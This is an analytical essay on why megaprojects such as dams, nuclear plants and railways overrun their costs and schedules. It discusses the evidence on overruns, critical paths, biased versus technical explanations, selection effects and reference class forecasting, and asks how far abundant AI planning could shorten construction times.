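# Megaproject overruns as evidence about what abundant AI planning could and could not speed up

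## What could late and over-budget projects tell us about AI?

A megaproject costs about a billion dollars or more and takes many organisations years to build. Typical examples are dams, high-speed railways, airports, nuclear power stations and offshore oil fields. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, estimated worldwide spending on them at 6 to 9 trillion dollars a year, roughly 8 percent of the world's output. Most megaprojects finish late and cost more than their promoters announced. An overrun is the amount by which the actual cost or duration exceeds a stated earlier estimate.

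This record bears on a debate about whether abundant planning by artificial intelligence (AI) would make power stations and factories much faster to build. "Abundant AI planning" here means a hypothetical supply of cheap, nearly unlimited design, scheduling, procurement and engineering analysis of at least expert quality.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how better hardware and algorithms could cut the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work at least fourfold a year, until the thinking that today's systems can do becomes a commodity and enables a large industrial build-out. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI and robots to set off an "industrial explosion", in which factories build more factories and output could double every few years or even months. Others expect slow physical and institutional steps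 to limit how fast industry can grow. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant guessed that AI doing all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of chip output from 7 percent a year to about 9 percent at most.

Neither side has much evidence about particular things that people might want to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people throughout the debate have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult specific technologies are to develop. Megaprojects at least have a long record of what happened when many trained people tried to build something big.

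### The argument in steps

Those who read the record as a reason to expect slow growth argue roughly as follows.

1. Megaprojects had ample engineering talent.
2. They were late all the same.
3. So something other than engineering thought was scarce.
4. So AI that supplies engineering thought will not remove the delay.

The argument has some force, though each step is weaker than it looks. If a rich country with good universities and experienced contractors still cannot finish a power station on time, it seems odd to blame a shortage of clever people.

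A project can employ thousands of engineers and still start work before anyone has thought the whole thing through. Among the common traits of megaprojects, Flyvbjerg lists leaders who lack deep experience of the field and keep changing, planners who see their project as unique and so learn little from others, and commitment to one concept before anyone has properly examined the alternatives. McKinsey's *Megaprojects* looked at 48 troubled megaprojects and attributed the overruns in 73 percent of them to poor execution, a category that includes incomplete designs, unclear scope and mathematical errors in scheduling. McKinsey is a consultancy that sells advice on execution, so it has a reason to find bad execution, and it chose projects that were already in trouble, so the percentage is a poor guide to megaprojects in general. Still, mathematical errors would be unlikely in the schedule of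 a project where careful thought was abundant.

A project can also have plenty of engineering thought overall but lack it where it is needed. For example, one team may draw a pipe and another a cable tray through the same spot. Even if both drawings are competent, the crew will discover the clash on site if nobody was assigned to compare them.

### Late compared with what?

The claim that the projects were late raises a different difficulty, because lateness depends on a promise. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives the usual formula for cost, and the same formula works for time:

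overrun = (actual − estimated) ÷ estimated × 100%

By convention, the estimate used to measure an overrun is the one available at the formal decision to build. The paper points out that the parties have sometimes committed themselves earlier, at what it calls the real decision to build, when estimates are usually lower. If a minister promises a bridge for $1.0 billion, parliament votes for it at $1.4 billion, and the builders finish it for $1.5 billion, the overrun is 50 percent against the minister's promise but 7 percent against the estimate parliament approved.

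If a power station's owners plan to build it in 5 years and it takes 9, the overrun is 4 years, or 80 percent. A perfect forecaster would have predicted 9 years and reduced the overrun to zero, but if nothing else changed, the station would have opened no sooner. An overrun measures forecast error, and eliminating that error doesn't by itself speed up construction. A slower project can even do better against its schedule. If the owners had promised 12 years and taken 10, they would have finished two years early, but a year later than in the first case.

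Much of the best-known research on megaprojects focuses on forecasting. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, treats overruns and delays as an underestimation of risk. It sorts the root causes into bad luck or error, optimism bias (unintentional underestimation) and strategic misrepresentation (deliberately low estimates made to win approval). *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) similarly argues that the real cause of an overrun is the planners' failure to estimate and prepare for problems such as bad ground, late permits and design changes, rather than the problems themselves.

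That is a good explanation of why the estimate was too low, but it doesn't explain why the work took nine years. The bad ground and the late permits are still part of the reason for that.

Forecasts can speed up projects indirectly, when people act on them. A team that expects bad ground can drill test holes earlier. Owners who are told a project will take nine years may choose a different design or build something else. But someone also has to be willing to publish the forecast. *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003) argues that promoters systematically mislead parliaments and the public to get projects approved, and that better information will not fix this without institutions that hold promoters to account. If this is right, abundant AI planning might not even eliminate overruns, which seemed easier than making projects faster.

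The size of an overrun is also a poor guide to how much time better planning could save. If the four extra years at the power station were spent waiting for a turbine whose delivery time the original plan had understated, better planning might recover very little of them. If the original five years contained clumsy sequencing that nobody questioned, the project might have finished in less than five with a better plan. Flyvbjerg reported a preliminary result that dams run 45 percent late on average, so a dam planned for 10 years would take 14.5. The debate about industrial growth should focus on how far anyone could shorten those 14.5 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that new power plants and high-tech factories have lead times of around one to three years, ignoring delays from permits.

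### The critical path

To estimate how much a project could be shortened, we need to know which tasks determine its duration. *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, describes the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. This path determines the earliest date the project can finish. A small pump house with five tasks illustrates this.

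| Task | Days | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Design the building and choose the pump | 10 | – |
| Pour the foundation and let it harden | 20 | Design |
| Order the pump and wait for delivery | 45 | Design |
| Build the walls and roof | 15 | Foundation |
| Install and test the pump | 5 | Delivery; walls and roof |

The table contains two chains of tasks. Design, foundation, walls and installation take 50 days in total, while design, delivery and installation take 60. The longer chain is the critical path, so the pump house takes 60 days. Building the walls in half the time would not finish the project sooner, because installation would still have to wait for the pump to arrive.

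If AI did the design in 1 day instead of 10, the project would take 51 days instead of 60. A tenfold speed-up in design would therefore shorten the whole project by only 15 percent. If the design still took 10 days but a different supplier delivered the pump in 25 days instead of 45, the project would finish 10 days sooner, not 20, because the 50-day chain of tasks through the foundation would then be the longest.

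A megaproject schedule has thousands of tasks, and its critical path is easy to get wrong. GAO's *Best Practice 6* tells auditors to look for tasks with missing links to other tasks, dates fixed without justification, and breaks in the chain of tasks between today and the finish. If a link is missing, managers may spend money hurrying the wrong task. Abundant AI planning ought to be good at catching such failures of reasoning.

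### Four kinds of cause

The argument's third step, that something other than engineering thought was scarce, groups together causes that AI would affect very differently. We can separate them into four kinds, all of which are present in a bathroom renovation.

A delay has a reasoning cause if better thinking about information already available would have prevented it. For example, the owner orders a 170-centimetre bath, although the floor plan they already have shows space for only 165, and loses a week exchanging it.

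Some projects run late or over budget because planners lack information that they can get only by measuring, testing or digging something up. For example, a plumber may not discover that the joists have rotted until the floorboards are lifted. More thought may help the plumber decide where to look first, but it can't replace lifting the boards.

A physical cause of delay comes from space, materials, process times, or the capacity of workers and machines. For example, tile adhesive needs a day to set, and a better schedule can't shorten that.

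Last, an incentive or authority cause comes from what people are rewarded for, or from who may decide and when. For example, the new window is delayed three weeks until the landlord signs, even though everyone agreed on it long ago.

A single delay can have several of these causes at once. The delay over the rotten joists may come partly from missing information and partly from poor reasoning, if last year's survey mentioned damp and the owner never connected it with the joists. The new timber also takes ten days to arrive, and the carpenter cannot start until the landlord agrees to pay. A very good planner would have read the survey and lifted the boards in the first week. The delivery and the landlord's agreement would have taken just as long, but the wait might have started early enough to overlap with other work.

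When causes of delay overlap, it is hard to say how much of the delay each one caused. If a factory spends the same six months waiting for both a permit and a transformer, removing only one of those delays saves no time, while removing both saves six months. We therefore can't tell from a claim that permits caused "half the delay" how much time faster permits would have saved.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, drew up a similar list in *Machines of Loving Grace* by asking what still limits progress when intelligence is abundant. He borrows from economics the idea that an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and argues that intelligence must also at some point run short of whatever it needs to work with. He names five such limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical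 laws. The need for data corresponds to information causes, and speed and physical laws to physical ones. Constraints from humans are largely matters of incentive and authority, and Amodei's examples include nuclear power, whose impact has been reduced by regulation or misplaced fears. Intrinsic complexity is an awkward fit, because nobody can calculate the storm that will stop the cranes next spring, and the builders learn about it only when it comes. Reasoning causes have no counterpart on his list because he assumes abundant intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a response on an economics blog, gives human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints more weight than he does.

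Even if the earlier steps of the argument are true, a shortage of something else does not show that AI would remove none of the delay. A project can be short of both good planning and electrical transformers, in which case AI would remove part of the delay. How much depends on what was on the critical path.

Amodei thinks that limits which are hard in the short run become softer in the long run, as intelligence finds ways around them. But *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, treats hardware deployment and regulatory approval as a separate bottleneck, additional to the thinking, that AI agents cannot shortcut however capable they are. The Samsung engineer offers a way to test these views. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and the engineer would reconsider if AI found a way to get there in hours without weakening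 the structure. Such a discovery would help later projects, but it would probably arrive too late for a plant already under construction, because somebody would first have to test the new mix and persuade a regulator to accept it.

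## How large are overruns, and which kinds of project have the worst?

The best-known figures on overruns come from a database that Bent Flyvbjerg, who held Oxford's chair in major programme management, began building in the 1990s. His team took five years to gather the first 258 projects, all in transport. By 2023, when Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published *How Big Things Get Done*, the database held more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries. The projects go back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. Of these projects, 91.5 percent went over budget, over schedule or both. Only 0.5 percent met their targets for cost, time and benefits, such as passengers carried or electricity generated.

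Lateness accounts for much of the 91.5 percent. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner said that a little under half of the projects came in on budget, so roughly five in six of the on-budget projects must have finished late. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives almost the same shares for an enlarged database: 50 percent on budget, 8 percent on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent on all three counts. The test is strict, since a power station fails it whether it opens a week late or ten years late.

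The 0.5 percent figure is the least reliable. Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public investments but cautioned that they had few benefit figures for most project types, according to ENR's *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*. Benefit forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were fairly accurate, but the benefits of rail projects fell 34 percent short of forecast.

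### Overruns by type

The table below combines two samples. The first is the original 258 transport projects, which Flyvbjerg et al. analysed in an earlier paper. The other figures come from the 2023 book, as reported in Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* and in the long extracts in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*.

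| Project type | Mean cost overrun | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 2023 database |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 2023 database |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 2023 database |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 2023 database |
| Major buildings | 62% | 2023 database |
| Rail | 45% | 258 transport projects |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 258 transport projects |
| Roads | 20% | 258 transport projects |
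| Fossil-fuel power | 16% | 2023 database |
| Wind power | 13% | 2023 database |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 2023 database |
| Solar power | 1% | 2023 database |

The order would probably change if the table ranked projects by delay. Nuclear plants ran 120 percent over budget on average but 65 percent over schedule. Olympic organisers can hardly ever move the opening date, so a team that falls behind has to pay for extra crews and overtime to catch up. The Games are therefore among the worst projects for cost, even though they nearly always open on time.

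### Fat tails

Suppose nine projects each run 10 percent over budget and a tenth runs 400 percent over. The mean overrun is 49 percent, but no project is close to that. If every owner had set aside a 49 percent reserve, nine would have tied up money they didn't need, and the tenth would still have run out.

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are far more common than under a bell curve. Flyvbjerg and Gardner put a project in the tail if it overran by at least 50 percent. By that measure, 76 percent of Olympic Games were in the tail, and those Games overran by 200 percent on average. Among nuclear power projects, 55 percent were in the tail, and those overran by 204 percent on average. Only 18 percent of software and other IT projects were in the tail, but those overran by 447 percent on average.

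These figures imply that the other 45 percent of nuclear projects overran by only about 17 percent on average. The median nuclear project therefore has a smaller overrun than the mean of 120 percent. In one set of 216 nuclear projects (194 new power plants and 22 waste stores), half overran by 67 percent or less, while a fifth overran by more than 202 percent.

Statisticians often describe a fat tail with a Pareto curve:

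share of tail projects that cost more than x times the estimate = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the point at which the tail begins, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If the tail begins at 1.5 times the estimate and α is 2, a quarter of the projects in the tail cost more than 3 times the estimate. If α is 1, half of them do. When α is 1 or less, the curve has no finite mean, so the average of past projects never settles down, however many projects researchers add. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared 23 types of project and found that only IT had an α of 1 or less. (No real project can cost an infinite amount, because somebody eventually stops paying, so the result describes the fitted curve rather than anyone's bill.)

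Even where a mean exists, a few extreme cases can change it a lot. ENR's *Study Finds Big Cost Overruns on Global Dam Megaprojects* reports that an older study of dams cited an average overrun of 207 percent for nuclear plants. The later book gives 120 percent. A few plants with very large overruns might explain much of the difference, and so might a different choice of plants or starting estimates.

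### How far can we trust the figures?

Projects enter the database when researchers can find both an early estimate and a final cost, so it isn't a random sample of the world's projects. For example, for one batch of IT projects, the team filed freedom of information requests with 26 US federal departments and collected audit reports and documents from public bodies. Projects run by governments that publish little are therefore likely to be missing. CleanTechnica's *The Megaproject Paradox* (2023) reports that Flyvbjerg travelled to China many times and repeatedly failed to get data on its megaprojects, although the country is building more of them than the rest of the world combined.

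The gaps in the data could make overruns look larger or smaller than they are. Troubled projects attract auditors and journalists, which makes their records easier to find. But an abandoned project never has a final cost, so some of the worst failures are missing from the data.

Any overrun figure for "all projects" also depends heavily on how many IT projects the researchers happened to collect. Percival reports in *When IT Projects Go Wild* that 5,360 of the 11,011 projects in the 2025 comparison were IT projects, of which about 41 percent went over budget. The share for nuclear power was 97 percent. Many of the IT projects are also far too small to be megaprojects. In an earlier batch of 1,355, the median planned budget was 3.4 million dollars.

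Outsiders have trouble checking these figures because Flyvbjerg's team has published averages by project type but not the full set of project records. The team also has a commercial interest in the subject, since Alexander Budzier, Flyvbjerg's long-standing co-author, runs Oxford Global Projects, which advises governments on major projects. Forecasts based on subsets of the data can rest on very few cases. For example, *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes*, published by the National Infrastructure Commission, the British government's infrastructure adviser, bases its schedule forecast for first-of-a-kind reactors on five observations.

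Critics also disagree about which estimate to start from. The book's table excludes inflation and, as is usual, measures overruns from the formal decision to build. Flyvbjerg and Gardner call this conservative, because starting from an earlier business case and including inflation would sometimes give overruns several times as large. But a later starting point doesn't always give a smaller overrun. Morby, in *Infrastructure project final costs average 80% above bid prices*, reported that British infrastructure projects ended up costing nearly 80 percent more than the winning tender. After Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticised research on cost overruns in 2018, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied that good practice requires one consistent definition and measurement. Consistency would make projects comparable, but it wouldn't show which baseline best reflects what the public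 was promised.

Other researchers have found a similar order with their own data. Boston University's *Investment Risk for Energy Infrastructure Construction Is Highest for Nuclear Power Plants* reports on a study in which the average energy project cost 40 percent more than expected and took almost two years longer than planned. The study covered 662 projects in 83 countries, and more than 60 percent of them went over budget, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). In an older set of power projects worth about $820 billion, more than 75 percent went over budget and the mean overrun was 66 percent, according to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*. Slides published by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, put the median overrun for nuclear projects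 at 110 percent and the median delay at 65 percent.

These sources agree that most large energy projects overrun and that nuclear power does much worse than solar, but they agree less about the amounts. A median nuclear overrun of 110 percent is far above the 67 percent in the set of 216, and the mean for all energy projects was 66 percent in one collection and 40 percent in another. I would put some weight on large gaps in the table, such as that between nuclear and wind power, but very little on the difference between dams and buildings.

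### Modularity

Flyvbjerg and Gardner name five types of project without fat tails: solar power, wind power, fossil-fuel power, electricity transmission and roads. They credit modularity, which means building something large from many copies of standard units. A solar farm consists of thousands of nearly identical panels, whereas engineers have to design a dam to fit its valley.

Repetition helps crews learn. By the fiftieth wind turbine, a crew has met most of the problems that the design can cause, and the planners can base their next estimate on 49 recorded durations. But the builders of a nuclear plant can't run it for a while, see what fails and then change the design, and few of them have built one before.

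Standard units can also come from a factory, where rain doesn't stop the work. Owners can often use the finished units while crews build the rest, so a half-built wind farm can produce electricity, unlike a half-built dam.

Flyvbjerg (2021) illustrates this in *Four Ways to Scale Up* with a school-building programme in Nepal that he helped to plan. The planners used three basic designs for 20,000 schools and classrooms, and officials and villagers chose among them according to the slope of the site. The programme covered its first 19 districts in about a year and finished years ahead of schedule. His other main example is a Tesla battery factory in Nevada, which the company divided into 21 blocks, each able to start operating as soon as it was complete. Construction began in late 2014 and some production in 2015. Flyvbjerg says a conventional project of that size would typically take five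 to seven years to start operating.

Neither example shows the effect of modularity alone. The Nepalese programme also had complete designs before construction began, simple buildings, and direct access to the head of the education ministry. Tesla had finished only three of the 21 blocks by July 2016, and Flyvbjerg still described the factory as under construction in 2021. Dividing the factory into blocks let Tesla make its first batteries sooner, but we can't tell from this whether it helped Tesla finish the whole factory sooner.

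### Other explanations for the ranking

Many modular projects are also smaller and quicker to build than one-off projects, need less digging, and face fewer safety rules. Any of these differences could explain part of the ranking.

Size probably contributes to overruns, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. The Boston University researchers pointed to diseconomies of scale, meaning that larger projects perform worse in proportion to their size. But mean overruns are 16 percent for fossil-fuel plants and 120 percent for nuclear ones, even though a coal plant and a nuclear plant can have the same output and both boil water to turn a turbine.

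Longer projects are exposed to more shocks. If an election upset or a supplier's bankruptcy has a 5 percent chance of hitting a project in any given year, it has about a 10 percent chance of hitting a two-year project and a 40 percent chance of hitting a ten-year one. Flyvbjerg says the likelihood of a cost overrun rises with the length of the schedule. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because trouble also makes projects longer. Modularity may reduce overruns partly by making projects shorter, in which case comparing projects of equal duration would hide part of its benefit.

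Work in the ground could explain why dams and nuclear waste stores do badly while solar farms, which barely disturb the soil, do well. But it doesn't explain why roads have no fat tail, since road building can involve moving a lot of earth, or why IT projects, which need no digging, have the fattest tail of all.

Regulation may explain why nuclear plants overrun more than coal plants, but Olympic Games and dams also overrun badly, and they have no nuclear regulator. CleanTechnica argues that China is a cleaner comparison because the usual Western excuses for slow nuclear construction don't apply there, yet wind and solar programmes still deliver much more electricity. But this is evidence about how fast each technology grows rather than how much its projects overrun, and a country can expand solar power faster only because it has decided to build more of it.

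More planning may also reduce overruns. Budzier told the Project Management Institute that most projects spend 3 to 5 percent of their total cost on planning, while those that meet their targets for cost, time and benefits spend 20 to 30 percent. If the extra planning causes the success, this is evidence that abundant AI planning would help. But only about 110 of the 22,000 projects met all three targets, and well-run organisations may plan more and also build better.

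Some projects fit the modularity explanation poorly. Flyvbjerg and Gardner call a motorway modular because it consists of many sections strung together. A railway does too, yet rail overruns have a fat tail, and their mean in the older sample was more than twice that of roads. They also call coal plants modular because workers assemble them from a few basic factory-built elements. If coal plants usually ran far over budget, someone who knew this might call them complicated one-off projects instead. A fairer test would have people rate each project's modularity without knowing its final cost, and then compare projects of the same type, size and ground conditions. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* is more cautious than Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book, and only suggests that one-off design drives extreme overruns.

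### From types to causes

The ranking is good evidence against explanations that apply equally to every project. The same country, with the same courts and universities, can build solar farms almost exactly on budget and nuclear plants at twice the estimate. If general incompetence or a slow legal system were the main cause of overruns, we'd expect a much smaller gap.

The evidence is much weaker about which cause is at work, because modularity helps in several ways. Building a first unit reveals information that no amount of thought about the drawings would have supplied. A factory eases physical limits on space and working hours. Choosing a repeatable design takes reasoning, and AI might help there, but an owner who needs a dam can't always replace it with a thousand small ones.

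The ranking also leaves out everything that happened before the formal decision to build. A solar farm that opened on budget and on time would count as a success in the database even if its owners had spent years waiting for planning permission.

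## Do overruns come from biased estimates or from technical surprises?

The estimated cost of the Grand Paris Express, a set of new metro lines around Paris, rose 58 percent, from €22.6 billion in 2012 to €35.6 billion by 2021. *Do Costs Run Over or Are They Underestimated?* (2021), a post on the transport blog Pedestrian Observations, asks whether such a project was always going to cost the higher amount. If it was, the overrun was only a forecasting error, but if changes and mistakes after 2012 added the €13 billion, better engineering might have saved some of it.

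### The behavioural account

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate the time and cost of a task, even when they know similar tasks overran. Planners tend to think through the steps of their own project (the inside view) and forget to look up how similar projects turned out (the outside view). The planning fallacy is a form of optimism bias. A planner with this bias would presumably welcome a correction, whereas one who engages in strategic misrepresentation already knows the estimate is too low.

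Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, concluded that the main problem was lying. They studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion in total, the first in Flyvbjerg's database. Eighty-six percent of them cost more than estimated at the time of the decision to build, and the average overrun was 28 percent.

They argued by elimination. If honest error explained the overruns, estimates should have been too high about as often as too low, and 70 years of better data and methods should have improved them. But most estimates were too low, and the 111 projects with a known decision year showed no significant trend in the errors over time. They also rejected optimism as the main cause, because they found it implausible that a whole profession would fool itself for 70 years without learning. The remaining explanation was incentives, since cities compete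 for national grants, construction firms want work, and a low estimate helps both.

Some planners have admitted to deliberately biasing their estimates. Martin Wachs, who interviewed American transit planners in the 1980s, met one who had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician seeking a federal grant. But Wachs's sample was small, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues didn't claim to have conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

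The 70-year argument is weaker than it sounds. The test gave p = 0.22, so the data are consistent with either a steady level of overruns or a modest improvement, which could easily go undetected in 111 projects with widely scattered results. Pedestrian Observations reports that overruns on American light railways fell to an average of zero after the economist Don Pickrell drew attention to them in 1990. Either the forecasters learned or the promoters became more afraid of exposure. Forecasters may also learn slowly because projects take so long that they have changed jobs before anyone knows the final cost.

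Honest estimates can also be too low more often than too high. Suppose a railway faces ten independent risks, such as a flooded tunnel or a bankrupt supplier, each with a one-in-five chance of happening. An estimate that leaves out all ten will hold only if none of them happens, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Such railways would overrun about 89 percent of the time, close to the 86 percent in the study.

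The World Bank's name for this way of estimating was the EGAP principle, for "everything goes according to plan". Flyvbjerg and colleagues don't excuse it, because planners know from other projects that some problems will occur, even if they can't tell which. The 1987 share prospectus for the Channel Tunnel allowed 10 percent for unforeseen circumstances, and the tunnel cost about twice the forecast.

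### The technical account

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers in Australia, put more weight on what happens after the first estimate. Governments often approve a project before anyone has finished designing it. As engineers complete the drawings, they find the project needs more steel or a deeper foundation. Politicians add a station, and crews redo work that doesn't match the latest drawings or fails inspection. These things can raise the cost even if nobody was deluded or dishonest.

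Some earlier research supports this view. According to *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, Nijkamp and Ubbels (1999) found that Dutch transport estimates were mostly reliable, with costs underestimated by 0 to 20 percent. They blamed price rises, incomplete estimates and project changes, and thought strategic behaviour had little effect.

It is often hard to tell technical changes from strategic ones, because an item that planners forgot looks the same in the final accounts as one they deliberately left out. While planning its Blue Line light railway, Los Angeles added safer level crossings, better pavements and new fences at substantial cost. Comparing the final cost with the original estimate is arguably unfair, since the city built a safer railway than the one it first priced. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters routinely leave out such items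 to get a project approved and then add them slice by slice, a practice known as "salami tactics".

### The 2018 exchange

The dispute became heated in 2018, when *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui) attacked the 2002 study. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) answered it point by point.

The critics preferred to measure overruns from the contract rather than from the decision to build, because governments make that decision at different stages of design. Flyvbjerg and colleagues gave a good defence of their choice, replying that the contract price is the right baseline for judging a contractor, but the earlier estimate shows how well informed politicians were when they approved the project. They also denied having called the earlier baseline a general standard, although Flyvbjerg and colleagues had described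 it in *Megaprojects and Risk* as the "internationally accepted standard for calculating cost overrun".

The critics also said that 258 projects were too few to represent the many thousands built over the period. Flyvbjerg and colleagues correctly answered that the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the population, so a poll of Iceland needs about as many people as a poll of the United States. But polls rely on random sampling, and the 258 projects weren't chosen at random. Flyvbjerg's team had acknowledged this in 2002, and argued that managers of the worst projects are the most likely to withhold their figures, so the true overruns are probably larger. That is plausible but hard to check.

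Flyvbjerg's side clearly won the argument over how often projects overrun. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) quotes Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui citing an Australian analysis of 836 transport projects, of which only 34 percent went over budget. But according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the analysts had no early cost figures for 68 percent of the projects and assumed that those had no early overruns. The analysts also removed 56 projects with very large overruns from their main source of data. Among 51 projects that they had researched by hand, 65 percent overran. Love's own earlier study found overruns in 95 percent of 58 Australian projects.

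*The cost performance of transportation projects*, a later study by the technical camp, has stronger data. It used a single Hong Kong public authority's records, covering about US$14 billion of work. Only 47 percent of the projects deviated from their approved budgets, and some of the estimates were too high. So a public authority can apparently avoid systematic underestimation, although one authority is little evidence of how many others do.

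The two camps disagreed most about causes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy, and said that no evidence supported delusion and deception as the main explanations. That second claim overlooked the planners' admissions. Flyvbjerg and colleagues said that scope changes, geology and bad weather cause overruns, but that the root cause is human bias, because planners know such things happen and still underestimate them in project after project.

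Like other explanations that blame the forecast, this one explains the gap between the estimate and the result but not the result itself. It also fits badly with the 2002 paper's argument that a profession would surely have unlearned its optimism within 70 years. If that argument is right, optimism can't be a lasting root cause.

The next exchange settled little. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, said that the evidence for the planning fallacy account rested on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, complained that their opponents had not answered 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors.

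### Overruns without bias

Estimates that are right on average can still produce overruns if governments use them to choose what to build. Suppose a government is considering ten projects that would each cost $1.0 billion. Engineers estimate the costs, in billions, as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so the average estimate is right. The government approves the four that look cheapest, with estimates totalling $3.3 billion, and they cost $4.0 billion. That is a 21 percent overrun, although nobody was biased or lied. The other six would have come in under their estimates on average, but they are never built, so they don't appear in data on overruns.

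Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, proved that this happens under quite general conditions. They also simulated it with 461 Swedish road and rail proposals. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that seemed to offer the most benefit per krona. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 (typical errors of roughly 30 percent), the chosen projects overran by about 15 percent on average. At 0.5, the average overrun was about 30 percent, slightly more than in the 2002 study.

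Tougher competition makes the effect stronger. In a simulation with an error of 0.4, choosing only a tenth of the proposals led to an overrun of almost 40 percent.

An important step in the 2002 argument was to infer dishonesty from lopsided errors. The simulations show that such errors aren't enough to prove dishonesty, though they don't show that real planners are honest. Selection could also explain why overruns persisted for decades, since it produces them as long as estimates are noisy and governments can't afford every project.

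Comparing types of project doesn't easily separate selection from lying. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that roads overrun less than rail partly because American states receive most highway money by formula, while big rail projects more often have to win votes. Competition gives promoters a reason to lie, but it also strengthens selection, so both accounts predict the difference. But selection can't explain the planners who admitted to changing their numbers. Selection should also matter less when a government would build a particular bridge at almost any price.

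### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky proposed correcting the planning fallacy by starting from the results of similar finished projects. Flyvbjerg and others turned this into a practical method called reference class forecasting. Here is how it might work for a tram line initially estimated to cost $2.0 billion.

1. The planners collect similar finished projects. They find ten tram lines, with overruns of −5, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 55, 80 and 150 percent.
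2. The city decides how much risk of an overrun it will accept.
3. The planners find the overrun that matches this risk and add it to the estimate. The addition is called an uplift.

If the city accepts a 50 percent risk of overrun, it needs an uplift that would have covered five of the ten past projects. That uplift is 20 percent, which gives a budget of $2.4 billion. Forecasters call this the P50. If the city accepts only a 20 percent risk, the uplift has to cover eight of the ten, so it rises to 55 percent and the budget to $3.1 billion (the P80). According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, owners of very large projects mostly choose the P80. An owner with many projects can use the mean uplift, here 38.5 percent, because underspending on some will offset overspending on others.

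Forecasters using the method don't have to predict what will go wrong on this particular tram line. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui call it a gross oversimplification to treat past projects as comparable and add a lump sum. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that the method simplifies, but say that about a dozen independent evaluations support its accuracy. One of these, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), compared several methods using data from real construction projects and found that this one forecast both cost and time best.

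Choosing the class is the difficult part, because a broad class may include projects that have little in common with the new one and a narrow class may contain too few cases. In the tram example, the P80 depends heavily on the one line that overran by 55 percent.

The first practical use of the method was on Edinburgh's tram Line 2, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The Edinburgh tram finished years late and hundreds of millions of pounds over the original estimate. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui count this against the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that a P80 forecast should fail one time in five, and that the planners later went back to conventional forecasting. Both points are fair, but together they mean a single project can hardly ever count against the method. We can judge it only by checking whether about a fifth of many P80 budgets overrun.

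Even an accurate method may not work once people know about it. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park reports that Britain made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003, and asks whether a technique designed to correct honest mistakes can succeed under political pressure. *Planning for the planning fallacy* gives an example in which contractors know that the client will add 25 percent, so they can bid 20 percent too low. If they bid $80 million for a job that should cost $100 million, the client's addition only brings the estimate back to $100 million, with no allowance for risk.

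### What would AI change?

If planners sincerely believe their optimistic estimates, AI could correct those estimates with little effort, for example by searching thousands of old project reports for close comparisons. But a reference class forecast already takes only a list of past overruns and simple arithmetic, so a lack of reasoning power is unlikely to be what stops people from making one. Access to data is a bigger obstacle, because the organisations that hold project records often insist on non-disclosure agreements.

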